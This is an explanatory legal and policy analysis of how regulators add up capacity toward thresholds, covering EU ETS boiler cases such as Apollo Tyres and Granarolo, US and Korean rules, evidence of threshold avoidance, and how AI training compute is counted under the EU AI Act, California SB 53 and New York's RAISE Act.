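The judges started from the minister's position that an authority must in principle add the maximum rated thermal inputs of all units, even if they do not run at full capacity. The word "rated" supports this, since several language versions of clause 3 use a word equivalent to "nominal", which engineers normally apply to the performance the manufacturer specifies. The judges also reasoned that if actual use were decisive, an installation could move in and out of the system through simple temporary changes in how much fuel it burned,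 and the authority would find it very hard to enforce the duties to hold a permit, monitor emissions and surrender allowances. A fixed rating lets operators know in advance whether those duties apply to them.

Article 27a(3) also suggested that idle units stayed in the calculation. It gave a special power to exclude backup units, and there would be little need for that power if idle units dropped out automatically.

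The judges then made an exception for limits that really do reduce capacity. An authority must take account of a limit if it meets two conditions:

- It is permanent. The operator cannot reverse it without major technical work or without the authority's permission.
- The authority can actually verify that it is permanent. The operator has to supply the evidence.

If a limit takes a unit out of operation and meets both conditions, the authority leaves that unit out of the sum. The judges based this partly on the Directive's requirement that operators notify the authority of significant reductions in capacity. An operator whose combustion capacity has really fallen below 20 MW must be able to rely on that fact. The judges also thought that ignoring a real reduction would go against the Directive's purpose of encouraging lower emissions at low cost. They drew on the Commission's guidance too,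 which accepts legal or physical limits if the authority records them in an enforceable decision and checks them regularly.

The judges left it to the Budapest court to apply these conditions to the three boilers. The software was probably not permanent by itself, since changing a setting is hardly major technical work. The company therefore had to show that it needed permission to change the limits. Its operating permit might have helped, but the judges referred to permission from the authority responsible for emission allowances, and an air-quality permit may come from a different authority.

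An operator who wants a spare boiler left out of the sum should therefore do more than keep it switched off. The safest course is to fit a physical lock that prevents both boilers from running at the same time, have the authority record the limit in a binding decision, and keep fuel records that an inspector can check against that limit. The operator can then no longer use the spare boiler for extra output on a cold day without permission.

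The Danish comment suggests that the judgment will probably also apply to other thresholds based on technical capacity, such as those for production. It also points out that a ruling against the company would have exposed it to the system's strict penalties, even though it had not received the free allowances that other plants get.

*Apollo Tyres* may also let operators use the 3 MW limit in a new way. Suppose an operator has eight boilers of 3.5 MW, 28 MW in total, and permanently reduces each to 2.9 MW with the authority's approval. The installation can still burn fuel at 23.2 MW, but if the authority applies the 3 MW limit to the reduced figures, it counts none of the boilers. The judgment did not deal with such a case. To prevent this, an authority could refuse permission for the reduction or argue that the limit applies to the original rating, although that argument fits poorly with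 a judgment that requires the authority to respect permanent reductions.

### Small installations that may leave

Article 27 and Article 27a contain the member states' options to exclude small installations:

| | Article 27 | Article 27a |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in each of the three preceding years | Below 25,000 tonnes | Below 2,500 tonnes |
| Rated thermal input, if the installation burns fuel | Below 35 MW | No limit |
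| Equivalent measures to reduce emissions | Required | Not required |
| Return to the system | After one year at 25,000 tonnes or more, or if the equivalent measures end | After one year at 2,500 tonnes or more |

Emissions from biomass do not count towards either limit. The sawmill that emits 3,000 tonnes from gas could therefore qualify under Article 27 but not under Article 27a. Hospitals of any size may also qualify under Article 27 if they take equivalent measures.

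The member state makes this decision and must notify the Commission of each installation by the time it submits its list of installations for the next five-year period. Under Article 27, it must also consult the operator and publish the details for three months of public comment, after which the Commission has six months to object.

An installation can leave the scheme only after three low years, but a single high year brings it back. If it returns under Article 27, it must stay for the rest of the five-year period. This deals with the judges' concern in *Apollo Tyres* about plants moving in and out as their output changes.

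Article 27 does not specify how to calculate an installation's capacity for the 35 MW limit. Clause 3 leaves out units below 3 MW when an authority decides on "inclusion in the EU ETS", but it arguably does not cover a decision to exclude an installation. The installation in the Commission's example has a capacity of 21 MW without the small units and 37 MW with them. If its emissions were low enough, it could qualify under Article 27 at 21 MW but not at 37 MW. Counting every unit seems the better reading, because the limit is meant to keep relief for plants that really are small.

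The two exclusions also have different consequences under ETS2, the new system that puts a carbon price on fuel suppliers. Annex III of the Directive exempts fuel burned in the activities that Annex I lists, so that operators do not pay twice. The exemption covers installations excluded under Article 27, presumably because they already have to take equivalent measures, but not those excluded under Article 27a, whose fuel is subject to ETS2.

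### Plants that may stay

If an installation falls to 20 MW or less because its operator changed the production process to cut emissions, the operator may keep it in the system, but only if it was included because of its combustion units. A glassworks whose melting capacity falls below 20 tonnes a day cannot use this option.

Suppose a dairy with gas boilers of 12 MW and 10 MW replaces the smaller one with an electric boiler in 2027. Its counted capacity falls from 22 MW to 12 MW. The dairy can then choose to leave the system, stay until the end of 2030, or stay until the end of 2035. The member state must offer these options and inform the Commission of any change to its list of installations.

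The option does not apply to an operator who gets below the threshold by replacing one large gas boiler with several small ones, because the operator has not changed the process to cut emissions. Such an operator would probably not want the option anyway.

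## When part of a plant belongs to another company

An operator can also try to reduce a plant's counted capacity by selling part of the plant to another company. The boilers stay in place, unchanged, and still supply the same factory, but two companies now run them. The CJEU decided the leading case on such a sale, *Granarolo* (C-617/19), in April 2021.

### The dairy's cogeneration unit

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea* (2021, judgment in Italian), the dairy company Granarolo has a factory near Milan with a heating plant whose rated thermal input is above 20 MW, and it held a greenhouse gas permit for that plant. In 2013 Granarolo built a cogeneration unit on the factory site to produce electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. The unit's rated thermal input was below 20 MW. The Italian authority updated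 Granarolo's permit to take account of the unit.

In 2017 Granarolo sold the unit to E.ON, an energy company, along with the licences and documents for running it and the right to use the land under it. The two companies also signed a contract under which E.ON would supply the dairy with energy from the unit for 12 years. Several of its terms favoured Granarolo:

- If E.ON supplied less than an agreed minimum, it had to pay Granarolo the difference between the market cost of the energy and the contract price.
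- Granarolo would get a discount after ten and a half years.
- E.ON needed Granarolo's consent for any work on the unit.
- Granarolo could buy the unit back at any time.

Granarolo then asked the authority to take the unit's emissions out of its permit. The authority refused in June 2018, and Granarolo challenged the refusal before the regional administrative court for Lazio, with E.ON's support.

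The Italian authorities argued that the sale had not changed how the plant worked and that the contract left Granarolo with decisive economic power over the unit. The unit was below 20 MW, so as a separate installation it would need no permit, and nobody would have to surrender allowances for its emissions. The authorities regarded the split as circumvention because, in their view, the aggregation rule exists to stop operators from dividing emission sources so finely that most small and medium-sized plants escape the system.

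Granarolo replied that the factory and the unit were independent in structure and function. E.ON could feed electricity into the public grid, so the unit's emissions would not necessarily fall if Granarolo bought less energy. Granarolo also argued that the aggregation rule applies only to units that already belong to one installation.

The judgment does not give the unit's exact capacity, but a 15 MW gas-fired unit running at full load for 8,000 hours a year would emit about 24,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Allowances cost roughly 6 euros in 2017, so covering those emissions would have cost about 144,000 euros a year, and avoiding that cost is a weak motive for selling a power unit. At 70 euros per allowance, the cost would be about 1.7 million euros, and an authority would have more reason to suspect that the company sold the unit to avoid it.

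### Technical integration

The judges first considered whether the heating plant and the cogeneration unit formed one installation. The unit was below 20 MW, so it could be part of an installation only as an attachment to the heating plant. The three tests for an attachment concern physical facts, so the judges held that the contract between buyer and seller could not determine the result.

The unit emitted greenhouse gases and so passed the emissions test. To pass the test of direct association, it had to serve the burning of fuel in the heating plant. Granarolo and the European Commission had argued at the hearing that it served only food production. If so, the unit and the heating plant both supplied the factory, and neither served the other. EPZ's coal store, by contrast, supplied the furnace itself.

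The judges were also strict about the technical connection. An energy supply connection was not enough by itself, because nearly every industrial activity has one. The connection must integrate the unit into the technical process of the listed activity in a specific and distinctive way. According to the file, the dairy, and in particular its heating plant, could keep working if the cogeneration unit broke down or closed. On those facts, the judges concluded that there were two installations.

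This makes a shared energy network weaker evidence of a single installation than the Commission's examples of pipelines and cables suggest. Factories often install several heat sources so that one can keep running when another fails. If an authority asks only whether each source can run alone, the backup counts in favour of treating them as separate. The authority should also examine the equipment they share. Two boilers may each be able to run without the other, but a fault in the water treatment and control system they both depend on would stop both.

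The reasoning also implies, oddly, that the cogeneration unit had been a separate installation ever since Granarolo built it. If a contract cannot determine whether equipment forms one installation, a change of owner cannot turn one installation into two. One permit may cover several installations on the same site if they have the same operator, but an installation below 20 MW does not need a permit. Granarolo might therefore have been able to remove the unit from its permit without selling it. The judges did not discuss this.

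### Control of operation

The contract did matter in deciding whether Granarolo was still the unit's operator. An authority may issue a permit only if the operator can monitor and report the emissions, so the judges asked whether Granarolo still controlled how the unit ran and therefore how much it emitted.

They found that E.ON had that control. It could increase output and sell the extra electricity to the public grid. It could also reduce output, provided it compensated Granarolo if deliveries fell below the agreed minimum. For example, if the contract price was 80 euros per megawatt-hour, the market price was 100, and E.ON fell 1,000 megawatt-hours short of the minimum, it would owe Granarolo 20,000 euros. E.ON would still have made the decision to cut output.

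The judges also found that the discount, the buy-back option and the need for consent to work on the unit did not let Granarolo decide how the unit operated. The Danish summary in MRF's *EU-Domstolens dom af 29. april 2021, 5. afd., sag C-617/19, Granarolo* (2021) describes the contract as giving the dairy some control over the unit. Under the judgment, a seller can therefore keep considerable influence over a unit without remaining its operator.

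The result could be different if, under the contract, the factory bought the fuel, took all the energy and decided each day how long the unit should run. The energy company would then be little more than a maintenance contractor, and the factory would have a much weaker claim that it had given up control. An authority should therefore check who decides on output and who can refuse an instruction to change it, and compare the contract with the unit's operating records.

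### Abuse of law

The judges then rejected the claim of circumvention. The aggregation rule determines how to add up capacities within a single installation, and they had already found that there were two installations. The rule also does not identify the operator, so it could not make Granarolo responsible for a unit that it no longer controlled. The heating plant stayed in the system after the sale because its own rated thermal input exceeded 20 MW, so only the cogeneration unit's emissions were at stake.

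That left the EU's general ban on abuse of law, which prevents people from using EU rules to gain an advantage by fraud or abuse. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), the CJEU had set out how to prove abuse. A German company had collected EU export refunds on potato products sold to Switzerland, but the goods travelled straight back to Germany unaltered. A court must find that the result defeats the purpose of the rules despite the company's formal compliance, and that the company intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

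In *Granarolo* the judges relied on a related formula from tax cases, under which the ban covers wholly artificial arrangements that have no economic reality and whose only aim is to obtain an advantage. The judges found no sign of such an arrangement in the file, and nothing that cast doubt on E.ON's independent business.

This is a finding about one sale on the evidence before the judges, who do not investigate the facts themselves. The Italian court's own questions described the sale as a step to improve efficiency. The Court of Justice of the European Union left that court to verify three points:

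- whether the cogeneration unit served only food production;
- whether the heating plant was technically independent of the unit;
- whether Granarolo had really given up control.

The judges did not qualify their finding on abuse in the same way. But the ban on abuse is a general principle of EU law, so a national court that discovered a sham could presumably still apply it.

A sham might involve a buyer with no staff or equipment, a nominal price, and engineers who still worked for the factory and took its orders. Most real sales would be much harder to challenge. Energy companies offer finance and expertise, and a factory may want both regardless of the price of allowances. If avoidance has to be the only aim, one credible commercial reason can defeat the accusation. The ban is therefore useful against crude arrangements but cannot replace an aggregation rule.

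### Two boilers of 12 MW

More money is at stake when neither part of a plant exceeds the threshold on its own. Suppose a factory has two gas boilers of 12 MW each. If they belong to one installation, they count as 24 MW. Running at full load for 8,000 hours a year, they emit about 38,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 70 euros per allowance, the operator pays about 2.7 million euros a year, before any free allowances.

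The factory then sells one boiler to an independent energy company. If the boilers are separate installations, each counts as 12 MW and both leave the system. Granarolo's sale could remove only the sold unit's emissions from the system, but this sale would also remove those of the boiler the factory keeps.

The possible results are as follows:

| Technical facts | Operators | Capacity to compare with 20 MW | In the system? |
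|---|---|---|---|
| One installation | One company | 24 MW | Yes |
| Two installations | One company | 12 MW and 12 MW | No |
| Two installations | Two independent companies | 12 MW and 12 MW | No |
| One installation | Two independent companies | Disputed | Disputed |

The final case is the difficult one. If the Commission is right that each installation can have only one operator, the sale creates two installations of 12 MW and takes both boilers out of the system. But the Directive lets an authority issue a permit for all or part of an installation, which suggests that two operators can each hold a permit for part of one. Annex I also adds up the units in an installation without mentioning who operates them. On that reading, both boilers stay in the system, and each company surrenders allowances for its own boiler.

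*Granarolo* supports the second reading, though not conclusively. The judges allowed an update to the permit on two conditions, that the heating plant and the cogeneration unit were separate installations and that Granarolo had given up control of the unit. If a change of operator were enough to create a separate installation, the first condition would be unnecessary. Yet the judges also wrote that Granarolo was in any case no longer the operator and was therefore entitled to the update. The two statements are compatible if a seller can transfer responsibility for a boiler without changing the installation's total capacity. The buyer would then need its own permit.

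An authority that follows this reading should first resolve the technical question and record the evidence, such as shared pumps, controls and steam pipes. It can then establish who operates each boiler. If it starts with the contract, it may let the companies choose the boundary.

The authority could also have a stronger case if the buyer were an affiliate, meaning a company that controls the seller, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. Common ownership does not by itself make a parent company the operator of its subsidiary's boiler. But it would help the authority's case if the parent decided how the boiler runs, or if the subsidiary had no independent business of the kind that the judges found at E.ON.

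### The American test for a single source

The United States makes control by the same company part of its aggregation rule. Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, a plant needs an operating permit as a "major source" if it could emit more than a set amount, often 100 tons a year of one pollutant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds activities together if they meet all three of these conditions:

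- The same person, or persons under common control, control them.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- They belong to the same industrial group, which generally means that they share the first two digits of their industry code.

The EPA adopted these criteria in 1980, after a federal appeals court held in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) that a source should fit the ordinary idea of a plant. The rule does not require a technical connection, so if a company has two boiler houses on one site with no pipe between them, the EPA would normally add their emissions together, whereas an EU authority would treat them as two installations.

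*Summit Petroleum Corp. v. EPA* (2012) depended on the meaning of the word "adjacent". Summit ran a plant in Michigan that removed sulphur compounds from natural gas, along with about 100 wells that supplied it through underground pipelines. The wells lay between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, across about 43 square miles, and Summit did not own the land in between. The plant alone could emit slightly less than the threshold of 100 tons a year of sulphur dioxide and of nitrogen oxides, so adding even one or two wells could take the total above it.

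The EPA counted the plant and the wells as one source because they worked together. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance and that a functional relationship does not make distant sites adjacent. The court sent the case back to the EPA for a decision based on proximity. In 2016 the EPA adopted a separate rule for oil and gas production, which generally requires sites to be within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment to count as adjacent. In 2019 it adopted an interpretation based on physical proximity for other industries.

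The CJEU took nearly the opposite approach with EPZ's coal store, treating the distance and the public road as irrelevant. A distance test is easier to apply, because an inspector needs only a map, but it lets a closely integrated operation count as several sources if its parts are far enough apart. A technical test can treat such an operation as one source, but it leads to disputes about how closely two processes must depend on each other.

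The American approach to control has moved closer to the one in *Granarolo*. The EPA used to give considerable weight to supply contracts and to one company's dependence on another, but it narrowed the test in a 2018 letter about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to process gas from a landfill in Pennsylvania. One company now controls another if it has the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air pollution rules apply to the other company or whether it complies with them. A customer that buys most of a supplier's output does not necessarily have that power.

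Granarolo would probably have won under these criteria too. The cogeneration unit was on the dairy's site, so it would count as adjacent. The industrial groups might also match, because the EPA sometimes classifies a supporting facility with the plant it mainly serves. But E.ON decided how the unit ran, so the unit and the dairy would not be under common control. That alone would keep them separate, because the EPA must establish all three conditions.

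### Korea's company threshold

South Korea's emissions trading system, which began in 2015, adds up the emissions of a company's sites wherever they are. It covers a company whose emissions averaged at least 125,000 tonnes a year over three years. It also covers a single site that averaged at least 25,000 tonnes, even if its owner's total is below the company threshold.

The Korean system could therefore cover the company with ten separate 15 MW boiler houses in ten towns, even though that company owes nothing under the EU ETS. If each boiler house burns gas at full load for 8,000 hours a year, it emits 24,000 tonnes of CO2, just below Korea's threshold for a site, but the company emits 240,000 tonnes in total.

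The company could respond by splitting its boiler houses among three companies, one with four and two with three. Their emissions would be 96,000, 72,000 and 72,000 tonnes, all below the company threshold, and no boiler house would reach the site threshold. A company in the Korean system is generally one legal entity, so the rule does not automatically add up the emissions of companies in a business group. An authority could still examine who really controls each site.

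Who buys the unit also matters more in Korea. If a dairy sold a cogeneration unit to a large energy company, the unit's emissions would be added to the buyer's total, which might already exceed 125,000 tonnes. A sale to a small company could leave the unit outside the system. In the EU ETS, a 15 MW unit that forms its own installation is below the threshold whoever buys it.

The three systems can therefore treat the same equipment quite differently:

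| Equipment and operator | EU ETS | Clean Air Act | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler houses in ten towns, one company | Separate | Separate | Added together |
| Two unconnected boiler houses on one site, one company | Separate | Added together | Added together |
| Two technically integrated boilers, two independent companies | Disputed | Separate | Separate |

### How companies move production between affiliates

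The best evidence that companies exploit the gap between a regulated company and its affiliates comes from China. In *Regulating Conglomerates*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the Top 1,000 program, an industrial energy-saving program that the Chinese government announced in 2006. It covered 1,008 firms in nine energy-intensive industries that had each used energy equivalent to more than 180,000 tonnes of coal in 2004. These firms accounted for 47% of China's industrial energy use. A firm could not get off the list by shrinking, because the government based the list on 2004 energy use. It could not escape by splitting either, because its energy target still applied to the separate parts.

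In practice, officials limited each regulated firm's energy use but not that of other firms with the same owners. Chen and colleagues used business registration records to find these related firms, counting ownership stakes of at least 25% at each level. A 25% stake does not require control, so some of the related firms would not count as affiliates in the strict sense. The regulated firms had 2,466 related firms in the same narrow industry, or about 2.45 each.

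The study first compared regulated firms with other large energy users that the government regulated only later. The two groups had followed similar trends before the program. Afterwards, the regulated firms' energy use fell by 13 to 16% relative to the comparison group, depending on the statistical model. Their output also fell, by 10 to 23%, but the energy they used per unit of output did not clearly change, so they had saved energy mainly by producing less.

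The researchers compared the related firms with unrelated firms of similar size in the same industry. Output at the related firms rose by about 12 to 15%. Related firms in neighbouring industries, which could not easily make the same products, showed no increase. This makes it unlikely that large business groups were growing faster for some other reason.

To estimate how much production had moved, the researchers had to allow for the related firms' smaller size. On average, each had only 19.3% of the output of the regulated firm. With an estimated increase of 12.7%, the calculation is:

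2.45 related firms × 19.3% relative size × 12.7% increase ≈ 6% of the regulated firm's output

The corresponding fall at the regulated firm was 14.5%, so related firms made up for about 41% of the loss. Unrelated competitors in the regulated industries also expanded, by an average of 7 to 8%. Allowing for both effects, the researchers calculated that the program reduced total energy use by about 4%, or roughly 48 million tonnes of coal equivalent a year. Counting only the regulated firms would have put the reduction at about 100 million tonnes.

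In the researchers' economic simulation, regulating whole business groups saves 10% more energy than regulating individual firms, at the same cost to society, because a group gains nothing by moving production from a regulated firm to an affiliate. The government could have used public ownership records to draw up such a rule, though the cost of checking ownership across thousands of firms might reduce the benefit.

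The Chinese groups shifted activity to existing affiliates rather than splitting plants to get below a threshold, and the limits applied to each firm's energy use rather than to a boiler's capacity. The study is good evidence that groups shift activity across legal boundaries, but because of these differences it can't be used to estimate how many EU operators would sell a boiler. Chen and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Colmer and colleagues (2020), who found that French companies in the EU ETS did not significantly reduce production and that their energy savings did not reappear at unregulated firms.

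The difference may arise because a Chinese firm with an energy limit had to reduce its consumption somehow, while a company in the EU ETS can buy more allowances. When allowances are cheap, moving production may cost more than paying for the emissions. That would also explain some of the evidence on investment abroad. Clean Energy Wire quotes Nicolas Koch, a researcher on a study of German companies, as finding that the system did not lead the vast majority of the internationally active companies it covers to invest more outside the EU. Koch considered the small effect in energy-intensive industries plausible because relocating is expensive in those industries. Transferring a boiler to a company next door requires no new factory, so this finding is less reassuring about threshold splitting.

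### Evidence at the thresholds themselves

If operators adjust their plants to avoid a threshold, unusually many plants should fall just below it. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) looked for this pattern in California, whose carbon market exempts facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. The study used emissions reports from 2008 to 2021 to compare the distribution of facilities before and after the market began.

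In 2011 there was no visible cluster of facilities at 25,000 tonnes, but in 2013 there was one just below it. A statistical test found a significant break at the threshold in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, but in none of the years before regulation. When Oumarou left out facilities that entered the data after 2011, the 2013 cluster disappeared. The proposed explanation is that the owner of a new plant can choose equipment that keeps it below the threshold, while the owner of an existing plant would have to replace equipment at high cost.

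These results are consistent with avoidance, but they do not show how owners achieved it. Some may have built smaller or cleaner plants, which a carbon price is partly meant to encourage, and others may have divided a large project. California also extended its reporting duty to smaller emitters at about the time the market began, so some apparent newcomers may have been old plants that had just started reporting. To identify threshold splitting, a researcher would need to know which facilities shared an owner, a site or a steam network.

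Growth among small emitters also does not necessarily mean that anyone planned to avoid the rules. *Within-country leakage due to the exemption of small emitters from emissions pricing* presents a theoretical model in which exempt firms gain business when a rising carbon price makes their larger competitors more expensive. More exempt firms then survive, including dirtier ones, and emissions move to the unregulated part of the economy. The effect is stronger if the exemption depends on a fixed emissions threshold.

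There is direct evidence that companies in the EU ETS responded to a threshold, although they increased production to cross it. From 2013 a cement plant lost half of its free allowances if its output in the previous year had fallen below 50% of its historical level. Below 25% it lost three quarters, and below 10% it lost them all. *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) examined 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement.

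They give the example of a plant that used to produce a million tonnes of clinker a year and now expects to sell 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50% level and keeps allowances worth about 3.25 million euros, at 9 euros each. The additional emissions cost about 0.72 million euros. The company gains about 2.53 million euros, less whatever it loses by making clinker it does not need.

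Branger and colleagues estimated that the plants produced 5.8 million tonnes more clinker in 2012 than they would have without the thresholds, about 4% of EU clinker production. A later version of the paper, *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, raised the estimate to 6.4 million tonnes. The result depends on estimating normal output during a severe economic crisis, but interviews support it. Company executives told researchers that they had moved production between nearby plants, exported more clinker or put more of it in their cement.

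Moving production from a plant well above the threshold to one just below it resembles threshold splitting. In both cases, a company rearranges its activity among plants to improve its legal position, while its total production may hardly change. The cement companies responded in the first year that counted, even though allowances were cheap, because a small change in output brought a large reward. Selling a boiler so that a 24 MW plant becomes two 12 MW installations offers a similarly abrupt gain.

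No published study appears to have tested whether plants cluster just below 20 MW of rated thermal input, so there is no good estimate of how often European operators split plants to avoid the EU ETS. The EU's public record of emissions trading is a poor basis for such a study because it leaves out plants that stayed below the threshold and does not give rated thermal inputs. A better source may be the national registers of medium-sized combustion plants, which EU law has required to include existing plants above 5 MW since 2024. A researcher could add up the rated thermal inputs of the boilers at each address, look for an excess of sites just below 20 MW, and check whether two companies run boilers at those sites more often than elsewhere.

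## Adding up the training behind one model

An inspector can examine the pipes and controls that make a boiler part of an installation, but the stages of a model's training have fewer visible links. A developer may generate data on one cluster in January, start the main training run on another in March and train the model further in August. An aggregation rule has to determine which of these stages count towards the same model.

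### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces its clause on compute as it stood on 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and therefore classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

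A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. A developer who splits training to stay below the threshold is therefore less sure of avoiding the obligations attached to it than an operator who keeps a plant at 20 MW. But the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it, so the total training compute still matters.

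European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. They left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising it to 10^26 because the present figure captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A higher threshold would cover fewer models but would not change which computation counts toward the total.

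California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training process adjusts its parameters to improve those scores.

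New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than 100 million dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments extend to the definitions, so details of the June version may no longer apply. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

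Under the cost condition in the June version, whether the law covered a model could depend on how much the developer paid for chips. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. At two dollars an hour, the training costs 139 million dollars and meets the condition. At 1.40 dollars an hour, the same training costs 97 million dollars and does not.

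### What "cumulative" covers

The AI Act does not define "cumulative" in Article 51. Recital 111 comes closest to a definition. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and guides its interpretation, but creates no duties by itself. Under Recital 111, cumulative computation includes the computation used in activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Pre-training is the main run, which gives the model its general abilities. Synthetic data is training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one.

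Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as its *General FAQ* confirms, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

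The guidelines use two counts of compute. Only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose. The broader cumulative count applies to the 10^25 threshold.

The three laws treat the components of training as follows. The column for New York refers to the June 2025 text.

| Component | EU, under the guidelines | California | New York |
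|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Continued training | Counts, even after release | Counts | Not mentioned, but probably part of training |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned, but probably part of training |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless publicly accessible | Silent | Silent |
| Distillation from another model | Excludes the other model's training | Silent | A separate test for the resulting model |
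| Merged models | Counts the training of all the merged parameters | Silent | Silent |
| Abandoned runs | Excludes them if only people learn from them | Silent | Silent |

Where a law doesn't address a case, a developer has to argue from its general wording. For example, California's phrase "other material modifications" could cover merging models, but it could hardly cover an abandoned training run, because the developer keeps nothing that the run modified.

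### A total just above the threshold

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data that it keeps private, and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, the total is:

7 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 = 10.5 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The model exceeds the EU threshold by 5%, although no single stage comes close to it. It is far below the thresholds in California and New York however the compute is counted.

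The developer can estimate the pre-training part from the model's design. For a standard language model in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two calculate the model's prediction (the forward pass), and four calculate how to correct the parameters (the backward pass). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 11.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

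A newspaper or research database would probably give this model's training compute as 7 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that such estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. An authority that relied on them would miss a third of the compute in this example and wrongly place the model below the threshold.

### Continued training and reinforcement learning

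A developer might try to split training over time by releasing a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then training it with another 1.5 × 10^24 under a new name. The European Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, which begins with the large pre-training run, so the total is again 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider must keep monitoring its compute after release and notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

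This reading is broader than the recital, which mentions only activities "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release does not count. The Commission would presumably answer that the improved version has its own deployment, and that Article 51 refers to cumulative computation without mentioning a release date. Without this reading, a provider could easily restart the count by releasing a model early.

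Training an entirely new model from random parameters does restart it. If the developer begins the new run with the old model's parameters, however, the guidelines include the compute that produced them. (A different rule applies if another company modifies the model.)

Reinforcement learning uses computation that is easy to overlook, because the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games, and only 10^11 to train on that move. A law that counted only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

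Erben and colleagues would count the practice games, because their value depended on the state of the program when it played them. The Commission's guidelines do not mention such attempts by name, but the attempts fit the rule for private synthetic data. The guidelines leave out the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. A developer who moved compute from the main model to a better reward model would therefore reduce the official total.

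These choices are becoming more important. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. A year earlier, they had not expected such a shift.

### Synthetic data

The European Commission counts the forward passes that produce private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed them to select the best 10.

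Whether discarded synthetic data counts can decide if a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example generated its synthetic data with a 400-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter per token, 2 × 10^24 FLOP would produce 2.5 trillion tokens. If the developer kept one token in ten and counted only the compute used for those, the figure for synthetic data would fall to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total to 8.7 × 10^24, below the threshold.

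The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count. The Commission's reason is that it may be impossible to tell such data apart from other public data, which is a serious practical difficulty. But the exclusion means the developer could remove 2 × 10^24 FLOP from the sum by publishing its own data. Publication would also give the data to competitors, though this may matter little if the data will soon be out of date.

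Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude reusable synthetic data whether or not it is public. Their method has two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts. A set of worked mathematics problems could be used to train any model, so the computation that generated it would not count, just as the work of writing textbooks doesn't. Erben and colleagues also want to treat companies that make their own data the same as companies that buy it. But they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Commission's approach is the better interpretation of current law.

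### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. If a law counts only the student's training, a developer can build a capable model with a small official compute total.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, regard this as the most important loophole in narrow counting. Their main principle is to count everything the developer spends "upstream" of the final system, including the teacher's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which the developer had used as a teacher.

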